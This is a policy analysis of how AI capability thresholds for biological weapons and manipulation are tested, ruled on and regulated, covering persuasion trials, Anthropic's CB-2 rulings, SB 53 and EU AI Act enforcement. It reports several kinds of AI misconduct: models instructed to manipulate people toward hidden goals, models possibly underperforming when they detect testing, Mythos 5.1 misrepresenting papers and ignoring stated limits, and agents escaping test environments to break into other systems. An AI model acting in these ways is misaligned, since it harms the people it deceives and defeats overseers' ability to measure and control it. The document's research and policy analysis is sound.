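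These results show that leading models can be more persuasive than skilled people in typed conversations between strangers. They are weaker evidence about spoken conversations, or conversations between people who already know and trust each other. They also don't separate fair persuasion from unfair persuasion, so a model could outperform people in every test without manipulating anyone.

### Measuring manipulation

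To separate persuasion from manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, investment and health.

The researchers assigned each participant to one of three groups. In the first, the model had a hidden goal, such as steering people towards a risky investment fund, and was instructed to use particular manipulative tactics. In the second, it had the same hidden goal but wasn't instructed to manipulate, and was told not to deceive anyone. The third group read the one-sided cards. Participants could then act on their opinion, for example by investing a small bonus or giving it up for a trial of a food supplement. The funds and supplements were fictitious, as the researchers explained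 afterwards.

Another AI model checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the tested model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when the tested model was given only the goal of persuading. If replies were independent, a five-reply conversation at the 8.8% rate would have about a 37% chance of containing at least one tactic. The 8.8% rate doesn't represent ordinary use, because the tested model's goal was still to persuade.

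More manipulation did not reliably produce more change. On public policy, both versions of the model produced more change than the cards, but telling the model to manipulate made no significant difference. It did affect some of the investment and health results. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less success, and attacks on other groups with more, but the tactics may not have caused these differences. For example, the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

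The results also varied by subject and country. The model had its largest effects on investment and its smallest on health, where the version without manipulative instructions strengthened fewer people's existing preferences than the cards did. The health cards were made to look like reviews from focus groups and were unusually convincing, so part of the difference comes from the baseline. Participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A regulator could not safely assume that a result for one subject and country applies to another.

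The measure of success has a serious limitation as a basis for a threshold, because it counts every change of mind, including those that came from a good explanation. An investor who understood the funds better after a conversation would count the same as one the model had frightened.

An experiment with right and wrong answers avoids some of this problem. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz while a persuader pushed them towards the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders also earned money for succeeding. When the persuader pushed the wrong answer, people chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 35.4% with a human, so the model's uplift over a motivated person was about 1.3 times. The quiz measures deception that costs people money, which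 is close to what a manipulation threshold would need to measure, but the stakes were small and the human persuaders were not experts.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested influence that people might not notice. The researchers asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one from a large catalogue, in which a random fifth of the titles were "sponsored". When a chatbot listed sponsored books first, 26.8% of people chose one. When the researchers told it to persuade people, 61.2% did, and only 22.3% of that group reported noticing any bias. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label reduced the share choosing a sponsored book to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. A chatbot told to hide its intentions was harder to detect but less effective, with 40.7% of people choosing a sponsored book.

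The shopping experiment also comes close to testing whether people stand by a decision once they know how a model influenced it. Participants could keep their book or swap it for $1, and could reconsider after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. Roughly a third kept their book at first. In the groups that faced persuasion, that share fell by about five percentage points after the disclosure, so around one in seven of those who had kept the book changed their minds. The rest may have liked the book, or may have thought a dollar wasn't worth the trouble of swapping. A drafter who adopted this test would need larger stakes to distinguish between these reasons.

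A warning may work better when the subject is politics. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports trials in which a short general warning helped protect the participants who saw it before a model tried to change their views. The same model may score differently with and without a warning, so testers should record what participants know about the model.

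Automated benchmarks are cheaper than any of these trials. DarkBench, for example, tests for manipulative design patterns such as flattery and attempts to keep users talking, which is relevant to the companion chatbot. Benchmarks can measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics, but not whether the tactics work, and simulated users may distort the measured frequency. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced people with simulated participants, Gemini used manipulative tactics more often. As with biology, the cheaper tests would be most useful if researchers had calibrated them against trials with people.

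### From an average shift to a harm

A trial can show that a model moves opinion by 2 points, but working out what harm that could cause is a separate step. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the European Commission's taskforce of companies that have signed the Code of Practice discussed this problem on 27 March 2026. The meeting covered how developers should identify scenarios for harmful manipulation and forecast when models might reach higher levels of ability. These scenarios are threat models, and for manipulation they also have to state how many people the AI model reaches.

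Suppose a million people are about to vote, and a candidate is on course to lose by 505,000 to 495,000. Voters' support for the candidate is spread roughly evenly from 0 to 100, and everyone who talks to a model moves 2 points in the candidate's favour. Only people between 48 and 50 cross the midpoint and change their vote, which is about 2% of those who talk. The campaign would need 250,000 conversations to switch 5,000 votes and tie the election. With a 10-point shift, it would need 50,000. In either case, it would need more if the electorate were polarised, with few people near the middle. The number also depends heavily on timing, because a conversation the night before the vote could have several times the effect of one the previous winter.

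Suppose that 100 people privately ask a chatbot whether to stop taking a prescribed medicine, and their average willingness to stop rises by 2 points on a 100-point scale. Each person may have moved by 2 points, in which case probably nobody would act differently, or two people may have gone from 0 to 100 and stopped taking it while the other 98 did not move at all. A regulator concerned with private conversations needs to know how many people changed a decision and who they were. Even a large trial may not reveal this. If one person in 100 is especially vulnerable, a group of 2,450 contains only about 25 such people, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

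The election scenario also assumes a quarter of the voters would talk to the model. In the trials against experts, the researchers paid people about £12 an hour, and a typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants in the election experiments also knew the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real campaigns. If a campaign invited all million voters and 2% agreed to talk, it would have 20,000 conversations and switch about 400 votes. Even with a 10-point shift, it would switch only 2,000. A campaign that has to find its own audience may have more trouble getting people's attention than persuading them.

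Hundreds of millions of people already talk to a chatbot every week, some of them about politics, without anyone having to invite them. If the model leans one way, they may be exposed to the same influence many times. Researchers don't yet know whether the effects of repeated conversations build up. In the quiz experiment, Claude became less persuasive as the questions went on, but participants had reason to learn that their partner was sometimes misleading them.

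Data from actual use could help answer this, and developers hold most of it. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at the taskforce's next meeting, on 17 July, the Commission's AI Office discussed using such information to complement pre-release tests. Usage records could show how many people discuss politics or medicine with a model and for how long. To find out whether the model changed their decisions, a developer would still need a comparison group, such as consenting users randomly assigned a version that presents both sides.

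## Deciding whether a model has crossed the line

Tests of persuasion and biological help seldom give clear results, so a threshold also needs a rule for deciding when the evidence is mixed. A regulator can wait for good evidence that a model has crossed the threshold, or it can act unless there is good evidence that the model has not. Both rules lead to the same decision for a model that knows almost nothing about viruses, and for one that has guided most of a group of beginners through the laboratory work, but they lead to different decisions for models in between.

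It is now unclear whether most leading models have crossed the line on biology. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models did well on most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. The laboratory trial with novices, which Anthropic had supported, did not settle the question.

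### How companies have used the two rules

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not firmly established that the model could help people with basic training make a known weapon, but it switched on stricter safeguards because it could not rule this out. It still takes the same approach to CB-1, its threshold for known weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5.1 crossed CB-1, but it applied the safeguards because it had already applied them to weaker models.

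A developer can also use a comparison with an earlier model to show that a new one is below a threshold. In May 2026 Anthropic judged Opus 4.8 to be below CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, mainly because the model was weaker overall than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already judged to be below the threshold. Anthropic ran only automated tests on Opus 4.8, with no expert panels or trials. This saves scarce experts' time and is safe if the new model is weaker at everything that matters. But Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on one of the five criteria in the DNA-screening test and on one measure of sequence prediction, so the argument depends on those differences being unimportant.

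OpenAI has also treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, "even in the absence of direct evidence", though its governance framework doesn't name the models. It uses tests mainly to help show that a model is below a threshold. It does not accept a high score alone as proof that a model has crossed one, and looks for further evidence from experts and outside testers.

Google sets a cautious threshold for models that are good at hiding what they do. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, a model reaches it if Google cannot rule out that the model's abilities significantly undermine human control. Its criticism is that nobody can tell which tests would settle this. Any rule of this type has the same problem unless it specifies what evidence would be enough to clear a model.

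### Anthropic's rulings on novel weapons

For CB-2, Anthropic has in effect asked whether the evidence shows a crossing, and each time it has decided that it does not.

| Model, 2026 | Ruling on CB-2 | Biology protections |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, May | Below, by comparison with Mythos Preview | Filters against help with known weapons |
| Mythos 5, June | Below, but near the border | Extra filters on advanced research in the public version; fuller access for vetted users |
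| Opus 5, July | Below | Narrower filters than for Mythos 5 |
| Mythos 5.1, September | Below, with some uncertainty | Same as Mythos 5 |
| Mythos 5.2, November | Below | Strong filters in the public version; fuller access for vetted users |

Anthropic called the June ruling on Mythos 5 much less clear than its earlier ones. The strongest evidence that the model had crossed the threshold came from an earlier run of the crop-disease exercise that Anthropic later used for Mythos 5.1. Three of the six teams included a plant-disease specialist, and the other three had a general microbiologist. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the teams' 16 hours of work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Several experts in other tests said the model had done work they would otherwise have taken to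 a specialist consultant.

However, the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it carried out plans even after detecting flaws in them. In another trial, five teams used it to develop catastrophic scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic also gave less weight to impressive test results because models tend to do worse in real work than on well-defined tasks.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace most kinds of world-class expertise, though it might do so in a few areas. It thought the model would probably speed up skilled, well-funded teams and materially improve their chances of developing a novel weapon. It therefore added the filters even though it had judged the model to be below the threshold.

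That was sensible, because a serious possibility of danger can justify protection before anyone proves the danger is real. But it means an outsider can't infer the protections from the ruling. The filters also didn't address theft. Anthropic thought a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting the model without its safeguards, for example by stealing the weights.

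Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5.1 sometimes misrepresented the findings of real papers, and that it planned laboratory work that ignored stated limits on space and staff. Anthropic had placed Opus 5 below CB-2 in July, and it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. thezvi agreed with the November conclusion, but doubted that this way of judging models would identify the first dangerous one in advance. Each new model looks like a modest improvement on the last, so there may never be an obvious moment to change that conclusion.

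Anthropic's policy has also moved away from such rulings. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy matched each capability level with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, reports that since February Anthropic has put less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on overall risk. The change lets Anthropic act before it is sure a model has crossed a threshold, but makes it harder for anyone else to say that it should have acted and didn't.

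### When precaution is worth its cost

The better rule depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose that failing to notice a crossing would cost 1,000, in any unit that covers deaths and money. Safeguards cost 20 and remove 80% of the harm. If p is the chance that the model has crossed, safeguards are worthwhile when

p × 1,000 × 0.8 > 20

which means when p is above 2.5%.

| Chance of a crossing | Expected cost without safeguards | Expected cost with safeguards |
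|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 22 |
| 2.5% | 25 | 25 |
| 10% | 100 | 40 |
| 50% | 500 | 120 |

A regulator could lose 380 by waiting until a model had more likely than not crossed the line. But if the chance of a crossing were 1%, safeguards would cost more than they saved, so even a cautious regulator needs some way to clear models.

A test can help decide whether a model is dangerous. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test flags 80% of the dangerous ones and clears 90% of the safe ones. It wrongly clears 20 dangerous models and correctly clears 810 safe ones. A cleared model therefore has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous (20 ÷ 830), down from 10% before the test.

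| Estimate before the test | If the test clears the model | If the test flags it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4% | 47% |
| 20% | 5.3% | 67% |

If the starting estimate is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, a clear test result lowers it to just below the 2.5% line, and the developer could drop the safeguards. If the starting estimate is 20%, safeguards are worthwhile whatever the result, so the test cannot change the decision. For a clear result to justify dropping the safeguards in that case, the test would have to flag about 91% of dangerous models.

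In the last column, a model that had a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing is still slightly more likely to be safe than dangerous after failing its test. A regulator that acted only if a model was more likely than not to have crossed the line would therefore do nothing about it.

People can agree about the test and still disagree about whether a model has crossed the line, because they started with different estimates of how likely that was. Publishing the developer's estimate before testing would help. If the model is stronger than one already close to the line, the developer would need to explain a low estimate.

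The other numbers can change too. When Anthropic launched the public version of Mythos 5 as Fable 5, it set the safeguards cautiously and accepted that they would block some harmless requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the average at under 5% of sessions. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic considers its safeguards just as robust. If the burden of safeguards in the example also fell by 40%, from 20 to 12, they would be worthwhile above a 1.5% chance that the model has crossed the line, so better-aimed filters justify acting on weaker evidence.

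Safeguards may also remove less harm than their designers assume. Constantin (2026) reports an 11-month gap in the filters on Anthropic's exchanges with contractors in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Paid contractors are probably less likely than strangers to misuse a model, so the added risk may have been small. But if gaps like this meant that safeguards removed 40% of the harm in the example instead of 80%, the break-even chance would double to 5%.

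For open persuasion, the same calculation may favour waiting for proof. Suppose people have time to notice and respond, so a missed crossing does only 100 units of harm. If safeguards remove just 40% of that harm and impose a burden equal to 20 units, they are worthwhile only if a crossing is more likely than not.

In September, Anthropic had to decide whether a model had crossed its Tier 2 manipulation threshold. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards had scored in the range for that threshold on a test of running influence campaigns. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared too easy for current models and used simulated people. Under its approach to CB-1, Anthropic would have treated the model as over the threshold if it couldn't rule out a crossing. Different rules for biology and manipulation may be justified, but a policy should specify which rule applies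 to each before the results arrive.

### Safety margins

A **safety margin** is the gap between the test result that prompts action and the level of ability thought to be dangerous. It allows for improvement between tests and for abilities that the testers missed.

Suppose experts consider a score of 70 dangerous. A developer tests its models every six months, their scores rise by 3 points a month, and users may find ways to get another 10 points out of them. The developer should act when a model scores 42 (70 − 18 − 10). If it tested every three months, it could wait until a model scored 51.

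Anthropic's first safety policy had a margin of this kind, meant to allow for a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish that margin, and that its methods could not predict it with confidence. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, so testers would not have to rush. More careful testing should reduce the margin needed for missed abilities, but a longer interval increases the margin needed for improvement between tests.

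OpenAI treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may find better methods later. It also includes "appropriate safety margins" in its decisions but doesn't publish their size, so outsiders can't tell whether it would act 5 points below the danger level or 50.

### Warnings before the threshold

According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, alert thresholds give early warning that a model may be approaching one of Google's critical levels. A high score on a virology quiz might set off an alert, but further tests might show that the model was no use in a laboratory. A model at Google's tracked level for biology, by contrast, could already help someone do significant harm.

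Neither arrangement removes the bias in whole-project thresholds towards finding that a model hasn't crossed them. To show that a model has crossed CB-2, testers need evidence about every stage from design to release, but doubt about one stage is enough to conclude that it hasn't. Suppose there are eight stages, the model is good enough at all of them, and each test has an independent 90% chance of showing this. The chance that all eight tests show it is only 43%.

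One proposed remedy is to keep the top thresholds but add intermediate warning levels, based on things that testers can measure. These could include how much time a model saves or how often a person has to correct it. The developer would decide what to do at each level before seeing any results. A simple version might look like this:

| Result in a team exercise | Response fixed in advance |
|---|---|
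| The model halves the time a task takes | Repeat the exercise with a control group |
| Generalists using the model match specialists using it | Filter advanced requests and vet users who need full access |
| Generalists also need few corrections from experts | Strengthen protection of the weights and bring in outside reviewers |

Mythos 5 would have reached the second level in June. Anthropic chose to add filters and vetting after seeing the evidence. A fixed rule would have required it to add them or publish a reason for not doing so.

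Small exercises could trigger these levels by chance. If generalist and specialist teams were equally good, at least two of three generalist teams would beat all three specialist teams one time in five. A response that takes little effort, such as repeating the exercise, can follow a noisy result, but a more burdensome one should depend on a larger trial. The rule also needs a way to lower the level, since later results may be less worrying, as in the September exercise, where the specialist teams scored slightly higher.

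### Outside review of the Mythos 5.1 ruling

Independent reviewers of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model was probably below CB-2. They questioned how well the evidence supported the ruling and whether the same methods would be adequate for stronger models.

They thought the decision relied too heavily on the opinions of a few experts. For example, only three chemists graded the model's help with chemical weapons. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0, the lowest grade. With so few graders, replacing one could change the result. The larger exercise for Mythos 5.2 was an improvement.

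The reviewers also suspected that the model had too few resources in one of the sequence-design tests. People spent up to three hours on it, which would cost $450 for a specialist paid $150 an hour. The model could use a million tokens, which would have cost at most about $50 at Anthropic's price for Fable 5. This comparison is rough, because the model also had a powerful chip and may need less time. But there is some evidence that a larger budget would have helped. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure when Anthropic gave it twice as many tokens, 24 hours and eight graded earlier attempts to learn from. Anthropic could settle the point by reporting scores at several budgets.

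The reviewers' most serious complaint was about outside access to the evidence. METR, an independent research group, tested Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, but Anthropic reported no comparable outside assessment of the model's biological and chemical risks. Outside experts graded the crop-disease exercise, but grading one exercise is different from checking whether all the evidence, including the unpublished part, supports the ruling. The reviewers wanted an outside assessor to see that evidence, question the company and publish a conclusion. This would not require a new laboratory trial, so it could fit between a model's final tests and its release.

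### How a decision goes wrong

Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. If it cut the share of dangerous models that the example test flags from 80% to 50%, a model with an estimated 10% chance of being dangerous before the test would still have a 5.8% chance after passing, more than twice the break-even level. In 2024 Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, but it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

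The tests may have understated what Mythos 5.1 can do. The experts used an earlier version that Anthropic had trained without safeguards, and Anthropic suspects that this version had worse judgement than the finished model. Poor judgement was one of Anthropic's main reasons for placing Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the finished model, so it kept the ruling, but with slightly less confidence. Models may also detect that they are being tested and underperform as a result.

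Saturated tests cause a different mistake, because they no longer separate dangerous models from merely capable ones. If a test flags every dangerous model and 98% of safe ones, a flag would raise the estimated probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to only 10.2%. People may still treat the flag as alarming, or stop paying attention to it once every model is flagged. Decisions about leading models need harder tests.

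Companies can also reword a threshold as their models approach it. Anthropic's new wording for CB-2 took effect on 26 May, two weeks before the company launched Mythos 5. Although Anthropic has called the change a clarification, its policy page describes a revision and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "updated threshold". In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi says the new wording is strictly harder to cross and therefore weakens the policy. The new wording does require more help, but Anthropic also lowered the level of harm required, so the threshold is not strictly harder to cross.

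Anthropic's defence, quoted by ConductAtlas, is that its reasons for placing past models below the old threshold also place them below the new one. Even if true, this doesn't cover Mythos 5, which came later. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 would probably help expert teams materially, and the February threshold was about significant help to such teams, though the model might still have fallen short of that threshold's requirement for extreme harm. A company could remove this kind of doubt by judging its next model under both wordings and publishing both results.

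The person who decides may also have a stake in the result. At Anthropic, an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision after hearing from internal experts. Google's framework provides for escalating difficult decisions, but according to the GovAI commentary, it does not specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

A developer bears most of the cost of safeguards, through lost customers and delayed releases, while other people would suffer most of the harm from an attack. Suppose the developer in the example would bear only 100 of the 1,000 cost of a missed crossing. If it considered only its own losses, it would add safeguards only when the chance of a crossing was above 25%, instead of 2.5%. It could honestly conclude that safeguards weren't needed, by interpreting each uncertain test result in its own favor.

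Outside review is a partial remedy. The policy Anthropic adopted in February requires it in some circumstances for Risk Reports, the company's regular assessments of all its models, though the models it had then did not meet the conditions. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of the company's shareholders, the power to request a review and approve the reviewers, which limits Anthropic's ability to choose reviewers likely to favor it. But Risk Reports come out every three to six months, and Anthropic made the five rulings in the table within about six months, so a review may arrive after the model it concerns is in use.

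## Attaching legal duties and keeping the threshold current

Crossing a threshold can trigger duties ranging from notifying a regulator to halting development. More burdensome duties should require stronger evidence.

| Duty | Evidence that can justify it | Cost if the model is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Notifying a regulator | An estimate of training compute | A few days of staff time |
| Testing for specified abilities | High compute or a high general score | From a few hours of computing to months of laboratory work |
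| Publishing a safety plan | The developer's size | Staff time and some loss of secrecy |
| Guarding the weights | A fair chance that this model or the next will cross | High spending and slower research |
| Restricting access | Tests that cannot rule out a crossing | Lost customers and blocked science |
| Holding a licence | The developer's own case that the risk is acceptable | A delay to every release |
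| Halting release or development | Strong evidence of a crossing, and no adequate safeguard | Loss of the model while the halt lasts |

Security should come earlier than its cost alone would suggest, because nobody can retrieve stolen or published weights, whereas a developer can loosen an over-strict filter later. Security also takes time to build. If a company needs a year to protect its weights against a foreign intelligence service, and its models may cross the threshold in nine months, it is already three months late.

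Restricting access is feasible, because Anthropic has done it without being ordered to. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* describes how the company limited Claude Mythos to vetted partners, mainly to reduce criminal hacking and give defenders time to adapt.

### California enforces the company's own line

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that sets out its thresholds for dangerous abilities and how it assesses them. The framework must also cover safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and the use of outside assessors. The developer must review it every year and publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

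The developer must then do what its framework promises. If it doesn't, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company can comply by keeping to a lax threshold, so the risk of a penalty for missing a strict one gives it a reason to promise less. The law's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention manipulation, so a developer doesn't need a threshold for it.

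OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which addresses both SB 53 and the EU Code, applies only to models that the two laws cover. The company's Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on a compute threshold, so it could apply to a small model with a dangerous ability, but it is a voluntary policy.

State laws of this kind also face federal opposition. According to Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap*, an order President Trump signed on 11 December 2025 directs the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

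### The European procedure

The EU also lets companies write their own capability tiers, but a public authority sees the full documents and can overrule the result. The first three steps below come from the AI Act and bind everyone. The other four come from the Code of Practice, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, and apply to developers that have signed the Code.

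1. A developer whose model reaches the 10^25 FLOP line, or that learns it will, has two weeks to notify the Commission, under the European Commission's *Article 52*. The law can ask for this early because developers plan training runs and reserve the computing power in advance, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains.
2. The developer may contest the classification in its notification. If the Commission finds its arguments unconvincing, the stricter duties apply.
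3. The Commission can designate other models on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel.
4. The developer confirms its safety framework within four weeks of notifying, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office receives the unredacted text.
5. The developer compares the model with its own risk tiers, adding a safety margin for weak elicitation, later improvements and safeguards that fail. It may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable.
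6. By the day of release, the developer gives the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the decision. It normally updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models.
7. If something goes wrong, the developer has between two and 15 days to report it, depending on the harm. A death allows ten days.

A signatory may replace tiers with another test of acceptability for most risks, but not for the four that every signatory must assess, which include CBRN weapons and harmful manipulation.

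CSET (2025) notes that signing the Code brings a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators assume that a developer that follows the Code complies with the Act, and that Meta refused to sign. Developers that don't sign have to show by other means that they comply.

The scientific panel is the part of this procedure best suited to a small but dangerous model, because it can issue an alert however little compute the model used. It can do so if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", according to the European Commission's *Article 90*. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, including Yoshua Bengio and Marius Hobbhahn, who helped devise the general capability score. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* requires a simple majority of the members, or 31 votes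 on a full panel. The AI Office then has two weeks to process the alert and either use its powers or close the case, according to Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025).

An alert must concern a general-purpose model, so a model trained only on protein sequences probably falls outside the procedure.

Members of the public can't easily start the process. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the AI Office's public complaints tool doesn't cover the duties on general-purpose models. A developer's staff can report anonymously through a separate channel, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer. A virologist who finds a chatbot giving dangerous help would do best to write to a member of the panel.

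### What the Commission has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models for testing, order corrective measures and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

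In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets, one covering security, outside testing and monitoring after release, and the other, sent to more than 30 companies, covering copyright and training data. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their safety duties.

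On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only the requests for information.

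These cases may show how far the Act applies to work inside a laboratory. It exempts some research, and the breaches happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the breaches. This matters for biology and persuasion too, because a model can cross either threshold months before its release. The escapes don't show how the Commission would judge a company's biology or manipulation tiers.

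Making that judgement would require specialists. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had asked for 100 safety staff in an office of 200. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on what companies tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

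### A licensing agency

If the regulator does nothing, a developer can release its model under the European system but would have to wait for approval from the licensing agency Altman proposed to the Senate. This is the biggest difference between the two systems. In Europe, the developer may submit its Model Report on the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office trusts the developer and has an interim version, and the release goes ahead unless the Commission intervenes.

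Delaying a model's release is most valuable when the developer wants to publish its weights, since a recall would come too late. Delay is also the simplest response when nobody can tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. A licensing law can then require the developer to show that the risk is acceptable.

The drawbacks are delay and a heavy workload for the agency. Anthropic alone ruled on five models in about six months. If an agency took 60 days over each, it would have an average of 1.7 Anthropic models under review at any time, and about 17 models if ten developers kept up that pace. An agency with 40 safety specialists could assign little more than two people to each review. It would probably end up relying on the developers' own evidence, much as the AI Office does now. Large companies could also cope with the wait more easily than small ones.

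A narrower licence would avoid much of this. A legislature could require approval only for publishing the weights of models that testers had not cleared, and let hosted models operate under supervision. The agency would then spend its time on weight releases, which nobody can reverse.

International proposals are more modest. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed a declaration by 22 countries in 2026. He noted its call to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". States would first need to agree on the thresholds for such a body to work.

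### Who should write the definition

Companies have a good claim to write the definitions because they have the models, the test results and most of the specialists. They can also revise definitions quickly. Anthropic has reworded its upper biology tier twice since March 2025, while the Code of Practice took eleven months to draft (Soder and Prović, 2025, *From Code to Compliance*). An unworkable definition does less damage if its author can fix it in weeks.

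The same speed lets a company change a threshold that its next model is about to cross. The Code prevents this less effectively than CSET argues. CSET's argument is that developers must fix their tiers in advance, even though they choose the level of risk themselves. But a signatory may revise its framework at any time if it records how and why, and it has to settle the text only two weeks before a release. A change as late as Anthropic's rewording before Mythos 5 could therefore satisfy the Code. A six-month freeze would protect better, with an exception for changes that make a threshold stricter.

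Company thresholds are also hard to compare. If OpenAI and Anthropic had identical models that could help a novice make a known agent but not release it, only OpenAI's model would cross its company's threshold for helping novices. Both companies could comply with SB 53, but a Californian official reading their reports would think only OpenAI's model was dangerous.

The AI Office is better placed than the public to compare developers' tiers. It receives every signatory's framework unredacted, while CSET points out that the Code requires published summaries only in limited circumstances. The AI Office could describe a few hypothetical models, ask each developer which of its tiers they would reach, and publish the answers. That would show how the tiers differ without revealing anything about a real model.

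Maldonado would take the definition away from companies altogether. She wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models, to write a definition based on dangerous abilities, in consultation with industry, and to update it regularly. A single federal definition would replace the different ones used by states and companies. But she doesn't say which abilities should count or who would rule on a particular model, and these are the hard questions. CAISI would also need a new mandate. Soder and Prović note that its mission includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technologies, which may conflict with deciding whom to regulate.

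Congress has not adopted the idea. The FRONTIER Act, which had not passed by early December 2026, keeps the states' compute figure.

The work could also be divided between a public body and companies. The public body would set the actor, the baseline and the level of harm, which are political choices. Companies would propose tests, which they know most about, and the public body would accept or reject them. A developer could then replace an outdated test within weeks without changing the threshold.

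### Notice, appeal and changes to the rule

A threshold based on ability gives developers less notice than a compute threshold does. Secret test questions reduce that notice further, because a developer can't check its score in advance. Driving examiners handle this problem by publishing the skills and the pass mark but not the route. A regulator could publish the abilities, the passing level and some retired questions, and let a developer that fails inspect the marking in confidence.

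The EU's appeal procedure is slow for the AI industry. The developer of a designated model must wait six months before asking for reassessment, and must give new reasons. It can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but customers may have moved on to newer models by the time it wins. A faster first appeal, limited to errors in testing, could keep a harmless model from spending half a year under strict duties because of a wrong test score.

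Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, someone who modifies another developer's model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. The guidelines judge this mainly by compute, with an indicative threshold of one third of the compute used to train the original model. The start-up that trained a free model on two million answers used less than a thousandth of the original compute, so it would probably have no such duties, however dangerous the result. Training a published model to stop refusing harmful requests also takes very little compute. The threshold spares thousands of harmless modifiers from these duties, but it would be safer if a change that removed safeguards or added a listed ability counted as significant however little compute it used.

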